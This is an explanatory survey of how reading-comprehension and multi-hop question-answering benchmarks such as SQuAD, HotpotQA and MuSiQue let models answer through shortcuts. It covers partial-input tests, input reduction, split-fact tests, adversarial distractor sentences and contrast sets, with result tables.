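Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, retrained models on altered datasets. To make a passage-only dataset, they kept each passage and its answer but attached a randomly chosen question. A question-only dataset is harder to make for span extraction, because without a passage the model has no text from which to select an answer. For SQuAD, they created substitute passages by placing the answers to all the relevant questions in random order and filling the gaps with random words.

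They applied the same idea to four other benchmarks. In CNN, a model fills in a name missing from a summary of a news story, with all names replaced by anonymous markers. In Who-did-What, it identifies the person missing from the first sentence of a news article, using another article about the same events. In the Children's Book Test, it reads 20 sentences and fills in a word missing from the next one. bAbI consists of 20 tasks built from short machine-generated stories. The table shows some of their results as percentages of correct answers.

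| Benchmark | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (exact match) | 70.7 | 0.6 | 10.9 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| bAbI, task 3 | 39 | 22 | 60 |

When filling in missing verbs, the model did slightly better without the story than with it. On bAbI's third task, it did much better without the real question. The tests revealed the least weakness in SQuAD and CNN, and Kaushik and Lipton called SQuAD "an unusually carefully-designed and challenging" task.

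SQuAD's passage-only result supports them. It is far below 70.7%, but well above the 1.3% that Rajpurkar and colleagues' random guesser scored, presumably because some phrases in a paragraph are more likely than others to become answers.

The question-only score of 0.6% is less informative than it looks. Each SQuAD paragraph has about five questions, so a model that picked one of the planted answers at random should be right about a fifth of the time. The much lower score suggests that the model could not tell where the planted answers began and ended.

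A small change in the construction produces the opposite result. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, inserted the answer at a random place in an ordinary passage from elsewhere in the dataset. DeBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, then scored 98.5% on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 89.6% on the unaltered version. Removing the real passage had made the task easier. The researchers suggest that the model used its background knowledge and its sense of grammar to spot the answer, and a phrase dropped into an unrelated paragraph probably does stand out. Neither 0.6% nor 98.5% is a sound measure of how much SQuAD's questions give away by themselves. (For large language models, which can answer without pointing at a span, hiding the passage is simpler, but it mostly tests what they remember.)

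SQuAD's good results on these tests have another limitation, which is that a partial-input model's failure only rules out cues that lie entirely within the part of the input it can see. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) makes this point and cites SQuAD as a dataset judged favourably because such a model failed on it. The paper demonstrates the problem with a dataset of sentence pairs, where the task is to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

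An artificial version has one code word in each sentence, chosen so that only the two words together reveal the label. A model can do no better than chance when given one sentence, but it can score 100% when given both, without understanding either.

They then looked for something similar in the real data. A BERT model that saw only the second sentence was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%. With that one word, the model solved 15% of the examples that had looked hard, although the word would be useless to a person.

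The main shortcut in SQuAD, Weissenborn and colleagues' heuristic, is to look for a span of the right type near words from the question. This requires both the question and the passage. A model with only one of them cannot use the shortcut, so its low score is not evidence of whether the full model does.

A closer test of this heuristic hides the words' identities but keeps the pattern of repetition. Sugawara, Stenetorp and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, replaced every word in the question and passage with a tag giving its part of speech and a number. The same word got the same number throughout a passage and its question, so "Virgin Mary" might become "noun7 noun8" in both. The resulting text shows which words recur and their parts of speech, but not their meanings. BERT-large, trained and tested on such text, still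 reached 61.2% F1 on SQuAD 1.1, two thirds of its usual 91.5%.

This is better evidence of a shortcut in SQuAD than either of Kaushik and Lipton's baselines could provide. However, the researchers took 20 questions that BERT-large normally answers correctly and judged that people could still solve 14 of them in this form, so people can also do some of what the model did with the tags.

### Cutting and scrambling the input of BERT models

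By 2020, BERT had replaced BiDAF as the usual model to test. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, trained BERT-base on five datasets and then tested it with damaged questions or passages. Two of the datasets are new to this report: Natural Questions, which uses real Google searches, and QuAC, in which one person questions another about a Wikipedia article. The table gives F1 in percent.

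| Test input | SQuAD 2.0 | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | QuAC | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.6 | 58.7 | 73.5 | 33.3 | 60.1 |
| Passage sentences in random order | 70.5 | 38.7 | 64.5 | 32.4 | 48.2 |
| First half of the question | 36.4 | 45.8 | 61.4 | 25.2 | 43.6 |
| First word of the question | 22.8 | 31.8 | 50.3 | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| No question | 49.5 | 30.4 | 32.7 | 20.2 | 13.4 |

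On SQuAD 2.0, BERT scores more than twice as high with no question as with only the question's first word, because about half of the test questions are unanswerable and a model that declines to answer gets full marks on those. When Sugawara and colleagues gave BERT-large blank questions from SQuAD 2.0, it declined every time and scored 50.1%. On SQuAD 1.1, where it had to choose a span, it scored 12.0% with blank questions. Sen and Saffari's versions of the other four datasets also include unanswerable questions, so their scores for damaged questions probably include some credit for declining to answer.

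BERT keeps 68% of its score on Natural Questions when given only the first word of the question, the most striking result among the five datasets. To see how much of this comes from answer type, Sen and Saffari wrote a program that returns the first person in the passage for "who", the first date for "when" and the first place for "where". It scored 35.9% on Natural Questions and 30.0% on SQuAD 2.0. Sen and Saffari do not say what the program returns when it finds no match. If it returns nothing, these scores also include credit for questions that have no answer in the passage.

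SQuAD 1.1 avoids the problem, and the question word seems to help very little there. In ablation experiments by Sugawara and colleagues, BERT-large scored 15.2% F1 when it saw only the question word, and BiDAF scored almost the same with the first word, at 14.9%. BERT-large still scored 12.0% when it saw no question. The Sony question, with its single date, is therefore not typical. In the earlier hand check, only 7 of 30 easy SQuAD questions and 3 of 30 hard ones had a single candidate answer, so answer type can usually help a model only in combination with some other cue.

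Sen and Saffari also replaced the answers to 10%, 50% or 90% of the answerable training questions with random strings of the same length from the same passage. With 90% of the answers replaced, BERT still scored 32.1% F1 on SQuAD's answerable test questions, compared with 78.5% with the original answers. On TriviaQA, its score fell from 46.8% to zero. They conclude that some SQuAD questions must be trivial.

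The experiment shows that SQuAD is easier to learn than TriviaQA, but not that its questions can be answered without reading. Random strings have no consistent pattern for a model to learn, and a tenth of SQuAD's roughly 87,000 answerable training questions is still more than 8,000 correct examples, from which a pretrained model could learn a good deal.

### Deleting question words until the answer changes

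The tests so far make the same cut for every question. Input reduction instead searches each question for words that can be removed without changing the model's answer. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) applied it to the DrQA Document Reader, a SQuAD model, and left the passage unchanged.

Let x be the question, y the model's original answer and f(y | x) the probability the model gives to that answer. The importance of word i is the amount of probability lost by deleting it:

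g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ),

where x₋ᵢ is the question without that word. The procedure deletes the least important word, recalculates the importance of the others, and repeats this until any further deletion would change the answer. To save time, the researchers estimated importance from the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word. They also followed up to five lines of deletion at once to find the shortest result.

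One passage says that before the Super Bowl, the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and the Broncos practiced at Stanford University. The question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The first word removed from the question is "Broncos", after which no reader could tell which team it means. The model keeps answering "Stanford University" as more words are removed, even when only "Where did practice Super" is left, with about 90% confidence in both the start and the end of the answer span.

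Reduction shortened SQuAD questions from an average of 11.5 words to 2.3. Feng and colleagues then showed people 200 questions that the model had answered correctly. People scored 80.6% F1 on the originals and 31.7% on the reduced versions. Given a choice between a reduced question and one with words deleted at random, they preferred the reduced one only 53.7% of the time.

Feng and colleagues attribute these results to overconfidence in neural models, rather than to the model never using the missing words and answering by luck. Ordinary training doesn't teach a model to have low confidence on nonsense input, so its confidence on such input means little.

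To test a remedy, the researchers trained the model further to answer normal questions correctly and to give uncertain predictions on reduced ones. Accuracy on normal questions barely changed, from 77.4% to 78.0%, but the average reduced question grew from 2.3 words to 5.0, and people's F1 on reduced questions rose to 51.6%. This suggests that the model's accuracy did not depend on its tendency to answer fragments, since training against that tendency did not lower it.

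The search is another reason for caution. An eleven-word question has 2,048 possible subsets of words, and the procedure looks for a short one that preserves the answer. Finding one is much weaker evidence than getting the same answer from a cut chosen in advance. In the Broncos example, replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" and checking whether the answer changes would be a more informative test.

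Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, found that pretrained models did not need longer fragments. BERT-base reduced SQuAD questions to 2.3 words, and XLNet-large reduced them to 2.7. This suggests that the fragments are not a side effect of poor confidence estimates, because pretrained models tend to have better estimates and would then need longer fragments. The fragments were not random either, since two models that differed only in their training seed produced fragments with 57% of their words in common, compared with 14% for random deletions.

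The remaining explanation was dataset bias, meaning accidental patterns in how people wrote a particular dataset. Longpre and colleagues reasoned that such patterns should not help a model trained on a different dataset. So they used a model trained on one dataset to reduce questions to fragments, then gave the fragments to a model trained on another. On average, the fragments closed 46.6% of the performance gap between randomly shortened questions and full ones. Training models to be unsure about fragments also lowered their F1 on other datasets by 2.7 points on average, though the effect varied widely. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the fragments may carry useful signals that people don't recognise.

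This is good evidence against quirks of a single dataset but much weaker evidence against shortcuts in general, because the datasets share a format and a shortcut can work in all of them. In their own example, the question asks for the name of the United Kingdom's sole remaining news cinema, and the passage mentions "the restored Classic", the country's "last surviving news cinema". The question reduces to the single word "news", which appears a few words after the correct answer, "Classic". Choosing a name close to a word that the question and passage share would also work on NewsQA or TriviaQA.

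They report that 40% of SQuAD's fragments are empty, which means the model would give its usual answer to those questions even if they were blank. This is hard to reconcile with the ablation experiments, in which BERT-large scored only 12.0% F1 on blank questions. The two teams may have presented blank questions to the model differently.

### What a model could do and what it did

A model that can answer a question from partial input does not necessarily answer it that way when given the full input. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) imagine a student who learns from examples that allow cheating. The student has to learn the tricks if the teacher withholds the text, but may learn to do the task properly if the text is available.

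Researchers tested whether a model ignores context when it could answer without it, using the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. On one dataset, a model that saw only part of the input got 70% right, while a model that saw everything got 91%. The researchers selected examples from two datasets that a partial-input model or a simple word-counting model had got right. They then rewrote the hidden context by hand so that the correct answer changed, producing 600 edited examples. A model that ignored the context would have kept its old answer and failed. The full model, a version of RoBERTa, was right 75% to 90% of the time for seven of the eight kinds of change, and 42% for the eighth. So it mostly did use the context, even on examples it could have solved without it.

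Elazar and colleagues tested SQuAD 2.0 models by keeping each question and replacing its passage with an unrelated one. A model that uses the passage should then report that there is no answer. Twelve models did so for 97.6% to 99.5% of the questions they had originally answered, even though question-only models had scored so highly. On one of the sentence-pair datasets, the corresponding figures were 46.9% to 81.8%. The researchers note that a model relying on word overlap would easily pass this test, because an unrelated passage shares few words with the question. The test therefore shows that the SQuAD models use the passage, but it does not rule out that they only look for words from the question.

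Low scores on partial input are also ambiguous, because a model may fail on a truncated question merely because it was not trained on any. Sugawara and colleagues ran some of their ablation tests both with and without retraining. When they shuffled the words within each sentence of SQuAD 1.1's passages, BERT-large fell from 91.5% F1 to 62.1%, but after training on shuffled sentences it reached 82.4%. When they shuffled the words of the whole passage, it scored 35.9% without retraining and 68.0% with it. Much of the original drop therefore came from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of word order. Sugawara and colleagues did not retrain BiDAF on two-word questions, so its score of 14.0% on them may likewise understate how many SQuAD questions a model could answer from two words.

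A model can also infer the hidden text. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested language models that write out their reasoning, showing them only the answer options of multiple-choice questions. The written reasoning showed that the models sometimes inferred the missing question, which the researchers consider less of a problem than following a surface cue. Extractive questions have no answer options, but a model can infer the question from the passage instead. Given "When did" and a paragraph that opens with a famous hack, a sensible reader would guess that the question is about the hack.

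## Multi-step questions answered without combining the facts

A multi-hop question needs at least two facts from different places, and the reader must use one of them to find or interpret the other. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" A reader first has to learn that the singer is Thom Yorke, then look up his date of birth. Such questions ought to be harder to get right by luck, since a cue that leads to one sentence shouldn't be enough. They also allow a more precise partial-input test, in which the tester hides one necessary fact and keeps the other.

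HotpotQA contains 112,779 questions. Yang and colleagues found pairs of Wikipedia articles where the first paragraph of one links to the other. They showed crowdworkers both opening paragraphs and asked for a question that needs both. The person or thing that connects the two paragraphs, such as Thom Yorke, is called the bridge entity. Other questions ask for a comparison, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams. The workers also marked the sentences that determine the answer, so a tester knows which ones to hide.

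In the usual version of the task, a model receives ten paragraphs in random order. Two are the "gold" paragraphs that the worker saw. The other eight are distractors, which a search program retrieved because their wording resembles the question. Yang and colleagues excluded 18,089 mostly single-step questions from the development and test sets, and estimated from a sample that 92% of the development questions were multi-step.

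### When one paragraph is enough

One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala was set up to protect. The gold paragraph on the reserve identifies the animal as the bonobo, and the gold paragraph on the bonobo gives its former name, "pygmy chimpanzee". The eight distractors describe parks, nature reserves, islands and a French commune. Only the bonobo paragraph is about an animal, so a reader can find the answer without using the paragraph on the reserve.

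Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) used this example in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* and built a model that can only work this way. Their version of BERT processes the question with each of ten paragraphs separately. For each paragraph, it produces an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. It then returns the answer with the lowest no-answer score. This model reached 67.1% F1 on the development set, when the best system on the leaderboard had 69.8% on the test set.

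People could also answer many multi-step questions without combining the facts. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 bridge questions with the paragraph containing the answer and the eight distractors, but without the other gold paragraph. The students scored 82.1% F1, compared with 87.4% for a different group who had all ten paragraphs.

The researchers then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand. Only 27 needed both paragraphs. Another 35 had weak distractors, as in the bonobo example, and 26 included more detail than was needed to find the answer. One of these is about the founder of Kaiser Ventures and describes him as an American industrialist who became known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, though the company's name is enough to identify him. A further 8 were ordinary single-step questions, and 4 had faulty or ambiguous answers. Yang and colleagues' figure of 92%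 is much higher partly because it includes comparison questions, but mainly because they looked at the reasoning each question was meant to require, not at whether the ten paragraphs allowed a shortcut.

Better distractors do not necessarily force a model to combine paragraphs. Min and colleagues took 50 candidate paragraphs for each question and used as distractors the eight that their model rated most likely to contain the answer. The model's F1 fell to 46.8%, but recovered to 60.1% after retraining on questions with distractors chosen the same way. Most of the original loss therefore came from the change in distractors, not from a need to combine paragraphs.

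In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) tested models that score each sentence without seeing the others, then pick the one most likely to contain the answer. The better of two designs chose correctly on 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for random choice. One question asks in what city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The sentence "The Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi" repeats so much of the question that a model can pick it without the sentence linking the family to the company.

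Finding the right sentence is easier than finding the right span, so such a model could probably answer fewer than 57.2% of HotpotQA questions. On SQuAD, where one sentence is usually enough, the same design chose the right sentence 88.0% of the time. HotpotQA is evidently harder for a model that reads sentences separately, though some of the difference comes from having more sentences to choose from.

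Chen and Durrett also found that the extractive format offers some protection against guessing. When they turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test with ten options, a model that saw only the question and the options scored 68.0%. A model that also saw the passages scored just 70.0%.

### Splitting the supporting facts

Testing a model that reads one paragraph at a time can show that a question is answerable without combining the facts, but not whether a model that reads all ten paragraphs together combines them. *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test for disconnected reasoning, in which a model picks out each supporting fact without using the others. The test works on any model.

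The tester splits the question's supporting facts into two non-empty groups with no overlap. The model answers the question twice, each time with one group removed from the text it reads, so it never has all the supporting facts at once. The tester keeps the answer the model gave with more confidence. If that answer is correct, the model could have reached it without connecting the two groups, so the question counts as cheatable for that model.

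Their example asks which country became independent in the year the Cold War started. One supporting fact dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and the other dates India's independence to 1947. Suppose the model behaves as follows (the confidence figures are invented):

| What the model reads | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the Cold War fact | India | 0.8 |
| Everything except the India fact | Another country | 0.3 |

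The tester keeps the answer "India", which is correct, so the question is cheatable. The model only had to find a country gaining independence, and the text mentions just one.

Two facts can be split into two groups in only one way, but n facts can be split in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways, or three ways for three facts and seven for four. The tester has to try every split, because a model might properly combine two facts and ignore the third, and a split that separates those two would not reveal that the third was ignored. The question counts as cheatable if any split gives the right answer. The test is therefore stricter for questions with more facts, since each extra split is another chance to get the answer by luck. HotpotQA is unaffected because the researchers treated each of its two gold paragraphs as one fact, which leaves only one split.

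The score for combining facts is the model's F1 on the original question minus its F1 on the split version, or zero if the split version's F1 is higher. The rest of the original F1 counts as disconnected reasoning. A model with an F1 of 1 on the original and 0.4 on the split version therefore scores 0.6 for combining facts.

XLNet-base, a pretrained model that can read all ten paragraphs at once, scored 71.9% F1 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 points remained after removing credit for disconnected reasoning. A much simpler recurrent network scored 60.2% and kept roughly as many points, so by this measure nearly all of XLNet-base's advantage came from disconnected reasoning. Because texts with missing facts might confuse a model, Trivedi and colleagues repeated the test after briefly training the models on 1% or 5% of the split questions, and the results barely changed. They also tested a version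 of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time. It scored 67.4%, but almost none of that remained, as expected for a model that cannot combine paragraphs.

That check shows that the test detects models that cannot combine facts, but the test may also flag models that can. The students in Min and colleagues' study could certainly combine two paragraphs, yet they kept 94% of their F1 when one was missing. The split test would probably have classed most of their correct answers as disconnected too.

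One reason for this is that the test requires an answer even when a fact is missing. If the remaining text mentions only one newly independent country, "India" is a careful reader's best guess. The other reason is that a reader may supply the missing fact from memory. A model that knows the Cold War began in 1947 can match that date to India's independence and so connect the facts properly. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that their test unfairly penalizes such a model.

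The 17.5 points may include unsound answers, because a model can fail the split version simply by being more confident in a wrong answer on the half without the answer paragraph. Passing the test would show only that a model seemed to need the facts together, not how it combined them. The result is best read as showing that, for most of XLNet's correct answers, the original question is not enough to tell whether the model combined the facts.

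### Making the missing fact count

To address this, Trivedi and colleagues let the model mark the text as insufficient. They replace each HotpotQA question with three versions, each with nine paragraphs. One version keeps both gold paragraphs and drops a random distractor, while the other two each drop one gold paragraph. The model must label each version as sufficient or insufficient for answering the question, and must also answer the version with both gold paragraphs. It earns the usual score for that answer only if all three labels are right.

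A model that always answers "enough" gets no credit, and one that guesses each judgment at random gets all three right one time in eight. In the Cold War example, the text also mentions a war that began in 1950. When the Cold War fact is removed, a model that looks for each fact separately may accept this war as the second fact. A model that connects the facts should reject it, because 1950 does not match the date of India's independence.

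When trained specifically for disconnected reasoning, XLNet scored 59.8% F1 on the original questions and 40.7% on the grouped ones. The one-paragraph version of XLNet fell from 67.4% to 44.1%, which is still a respectable score for a model that cannot connect facts. It classified the text as sufficient if it counted more than one paragraph that looked relevant.

The lower scores had two other possible explanations. The first was that scoring in groups is stricter. To test this, the researchers made groups of three complete versions, each missing a different distractor, and XLNet's exact match hardly fell. The second was that some of the "insufficient" texts might have been sufficient because a distractor happened to contain the missing fact. This happened twice in a check of 115 questions with one random distractor each. The researchers estimated that such cases would lower a human reader's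 exact match by about 6 points, while the observed drop was about 18.

### Building questions one step at a time

In *MuSiQue* (2021), Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues next tried to write questions that models couldn't answer by skipping steps. They suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, and can answer the last step without the earlier ones with probability r. If the steps are independent, the model succeeds with probability pᵏ when it works through all k steps, and with probability r when it skips to the last one, however long the question is. At p = 0.9, working through every step succeeds 81% of the time for two steps and 66% for four, so if r is 0.7, skipping is the better strategy for four-step questions. A good dataset therefore needs r to be lower than pᵏ.

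To achieve this, the team took single-step questions from five existing datasets, including SQuAD and Natural Questions, and joined pairs in which the answer to one question appears in the other. For example:

1. Who was the first President of Namibia? (Sam Nujoma)
2. Who succeeded Sam Nujoma? (Hifikepunye Pohamba)

Together they make "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

A pair had to pass two checks. Two trained models tried to answer the opening question without any passage, and the team rejected the question if their average F1 was 0.5 or more. This removed questions that a model could answer from memory or from the wording. For the closing question, the team hid the name that links the two steps, as in "Who succeeded ___?", and gave the models the correct paragraph with nine distractors. They kept the question if average F1 was at most 0.25, or at most 0.75 if the models did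 not reliably identify the supporting paragraph. About three quarters of opening questions passed, but only 26.5% of closing ones did, so most closing questions were too easy to answer without the linking name.

The team linked the surviving pairs into questions of two to four steps, and crowdworkers turned them into natural English. Each of the 24,814 questions comes with 20 paragraphs. The distractors are paragraphs that answer other single-step questions, so the gold paragraphs aren't the only ones of their kind. The training questions share no single-step question, answer or supporting paragraph with the development and test questions.

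The next table compares MuSiQue with HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, another Wikipedia dataset of multi-hop questions. The models trained on 20,000 questions from each dataset, and scores are answer F1 in percent.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Model that reads one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Model trained on split supporting facts | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |
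| Question only | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Paragraphs only | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |

MuSiQue questions are clearly harder to answer without combining facts, but they are also harder in general. The type of model used for the split test scored 79.5% on intact 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 47.3% on intact MuSiQue questions. On both benchmarks, its score on split facts was about 80% of its score on intact ones. MuSiQue's lower split-fact score is therefore not good evidence that a larger share of a model's correct answers depends on combining facts.

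When the team left out the checks, however, the one-paragraph model's score rose from 32.0% to 59.2%, although a program wrote the questions for this comparison. When the team kept the checks but split the questions at random between training and testing, the score rose to 85.1%, presumably because many of the same single steps appeared in training. The checks are also imperfect, since about a fifth of the closing questions in the finished development set would have failed them if the team had repeated the process with models trained on MuSiQue itself.

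A second version of the dataset pairs every question with an unanswerable copy, made by removing the information needed for one step. A model gets credit only if it gets both right. On the test set, this lowered the one-paragraph model's F1 from 35.7% to 2.3%, while the F1 of the best model that could read across paragraphs fell from 52.3% to 34.8%.

### Removing facts from current models' texts

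Large language models can also answer multi-hop questions when a needed fact is missing. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, removed the paragraph containing the bridge entity from HotpotQA questions. Llama-2-13B, with no special training on HotpotQA, still scored 44.2% F1, compared with 68.7% on a somewhat different set of intact questions.

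They also asked the same model each step of 1,000 questions separately. On 10.7% of the questions, it got the full question right but at least one step wrong. These made up about a fifth of its correct answers, compared with close to half for earlier models trained on the dataset. This mismatch suggests a bypass but doesn't prove one, because a model may fail a separate step because of its wording, even if it handled that step correctly within the full question. More often, on 25% of questions, the model got both steps right but the full question wrong.

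*REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max by deleting the evidence for one step at a time. On average, 83% of the models' correct answers on HotpotQA stayed correct after a deletion, as did 73% on MuSiQue, despite its filters. Deleting a similar amount of background text left accuracy almost unchanged, so the other answers probably failed because evidence was missing, not because the text was shorter. Some of the answers that stayed correct surely came from memory, as these models have learned a great deal of Wikipedia.

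A model can also give the same answer after one supporting text is removed if the remaining text still supports it. *CUE-R* (2026) reports an experiment with a smaller model, Qwen-3 8B, on 51 HotpotQA questions. In 13.7% of cases, removing either supporting text alone left the answer unchanged, but removing both made it wrong. The model was using the evidence in those cases, but removing one text at a time would not have shown this.

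Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions so that they would be harder to answer with a fact missing. They replaced the names with invented ones, so that a model could not answer from memory, and for each step they added a complete chain of facts leading to a wrong answer. In their example, Evan Hale's son wrote a manuscript now in the Harbor Museum, and his nephew wrote one now in the West Museum. A model asked where the son's manuscript is can tell which museum is correct only from the family relationship.

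The share of correct answers that stayed correct after a fact was deleted fell from 73% to about 6%. Part of that drop is by design, since removing the true fact leaves the false trail as the most complete one, and a sensible reader might follow it too. But the models still answered between 68.5% and 83.5% of the rebuilt questions correctly when they had the full text. Because the rebuilt questions rule out memory and the easy shortcuts, this is fairly strong evidence that the models can combine facts, even though their correct answers to the original questions could not show it.

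## Tests that alter the passage or the question

A tester can also leave the input complete but edit it. A model that reads the passage should change its answer if the edit changes the correct answer, and keep it otherwise. In the Sony passage, replacing "November 2014" with "March 2012" changes the correct answer, but adding a sentence about the date of an attack on another film studio does not.

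### Distracting sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, wanted to know whether published SQuAD systems had learned much more than to pick a span of the right type near words from the question. They added a sentence to the end of each passage that resembles an answer to the question but concerns something else. They built it in four steps:

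1. A program changes the meaning of the question by replacing nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about an NBC division and foreign distribution.
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, using a fixed list of 26 types. Here the fake answer is "Central Park".
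3. About 50 hand-written rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the grammar, and three others throw out any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the real answer.

This leaves up to five usable sentences per question. The main test, AddSent, tries all of them on the system and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A milder test, AddOneSent, picks one at random. Jia and Liang ran both on 1,000 SQuAD development questions with sixteen systems. Average F1 fell from 75.4% to 36.4% with the worst sentence and to 46.6% with a random one.

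| System | Original F1 | F1, random sentence | F1, worst sentence | Rank, worst sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet, ensemble | 81.1 | 49.8 | 39.4 | 5= |
| SEDT, ensemble | 80.1 | 46.5 | 35.0 | 10 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 46.9 | 34.2 | 12 |
| Mnemonic Reader, ensemble | 79.1 | 55.3 | 46.2 | 2 |
| Ruminating Reader | 78.8 | 47.7 | 37.4 | 9 |
| jNet | 78.6 | 47.0 | 37.9 | 7 |
| Mnemonic Reader, single | 78.5 | 56.0 | 46.6 | 1 |
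| ReasoNet, single | 78.2 | 50.3 | 39.4 | 5= |
| MPCM, single | 77.0 | 50.0 | 40.3 | 3 |
| SEDT, single | 76.9 | 44.8 | 33.9 | 13 |
| RaSOR | 76.2 | 49.5 | 39.5 | 4 |
| BiDAF, single | 75.5 | 45.7 | 34.3 | 11 |
| Match-LSTM, ensemble | 75.4 | 41.8 | 29.4 | 14 |
| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 39.0 | 27.3 | 15 |
| Dynamic Chunk Reader | 69.3 | 45.1 | 37.8 | 8 |
| Logistic regression | 50.4 | 30.4 | 23.2 | 16 |

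The order changed a good deal, with the single Mnemonic Reader rising from seventh to first and the BiDAF ensemble falling from third to twelfth. With 1,000 questions, each score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so many of the smaller moves may be noise. The two Mnemonic Readers lead by about six points in both tests, which is too large a gap to be noise. Other reversals depend on the test. For example, the BiDAF ensemble trails Dynamic Chunk Reader with the worst sentence but still beats it with a random one.

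AddSent is a harsh test because it gives a system up to five chances to fail, and even a good reader makes occasional mistakes. Crowdworkers scored 92.6% on the original questions, 89.2% with a randomly chosen added sentence and 79.5% with the worst one, based on the majority of three answers. Only 27.3% of their new errors with the worst sentence were answers taken from the added text. The random-sentence results are therefore the fairer comparison. Systems still lost about 29 points on average in that test, while people lost 3.4.

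The systems' errors had a clearer cause. Jia and Liang looked at questions that four of the systems had first answered exactly right and then got wrong. In 96.6% of these cases, the new answer came from the added sentence. We would expect this from a model that looks for the sentence most like the question. Its original answer would have been right because no other sentence in the passage resembled the question more closely.

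The answers that survived are not necessarily sound either. Among the BiDAF ensemble's surviving answers, 41.5% came from questions that shared four consecutive words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of the answers it lost. A model that only matches words can still keep a right answer if the question closely matches the sentence containing the answer.

### Contrast sets

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed making small edits to test questions by hand, usually changing the right answer. A contrast set is a test question together with one or more edited versions. The researchers recommend that the edits be written by the dataset's creators, who know what it is supposed to test, and without looking at a model's output, so that the edits don't target one model's quirks.

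One of their ten datasets is Quoref, which requires a reader to work out who or what an expression refers to. In one passage, the secret agent Matt Helm must stop the sinister Tung-Tze, "armed with spy gadgets". The question asks who is armed. Inserting "even though he is" before "armed" changes the answer from Helm to Tung-Tze. Nearly every word stays the same, so any cue based on shared words is as strong as before.

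A model based on XLNet scored 70.5% F1 on Quoref's original test and 55.4% on the edited questions. On DROP, whose questions often require counting, sorting or arithmetic, another model fell from 79.9% to 54.2%. DROP's questions about the order of events usually follow the order of the paragraph, so models can use position as a cue. The model scored 47.3% on edits that reordered events and 67.5% on edits that added a reasoning step. The researchers also tested themselves on Quoref edits they hadn't written, and their score fell from 95.2% to 88.4%. This suggests the edited questions are somewhat harder for people, but not by enough to explain the model's 15-point loss.

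Gardner and colleagues also measured consistency, the share of contrast sets in which the model gets every version right, including the original. It was 29.9% on Quoref and 39.0% on DROP. These figures are low partly because a set can contain several edits. A model with a 70% chance of answering each of three unrelated questions correctly would get all three right 34% of the time.

### Computing consistency and DICE

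With exactly two versions per question, the calculation is simple. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2024), in *Investigating a Benchmark for Training-set free Evaluation of Linguistic Capabilities*, give formulas for two scores. Let N be the set of pairs, B+ the pairs whose original version the model answers correctly, and I+ the pairs whose edited version it answers correctly. Then

consistency = |B+ ∩ I+| / |N|

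DICE = |B+ ∩ I+| / |B+|

where the vertical bars count the pairs in a set and ∩ selects pairs that belong to both. DICE stands for Domain Independent Consistency Evaluation. Suppose a model answers ten pairs as follows:

| | Edited version right | Edited version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 4 | 4 |
| Original wrong | 1 | 1 |

The model's ordinary accuracy is 8/10, or 80%. Its consistency is 4/10, or 40%, and its DICE score is 4/8, or 50%. DICE is higher because it excludes the two originals that the model got wrong. It is more useful for studying lucky guesses because it measures the share of correctly answered originals for which the model also answers the edited version correctly. The pair in the bottom left corner, which the model got right only after the edit, adds nothing to consistency or DICE.

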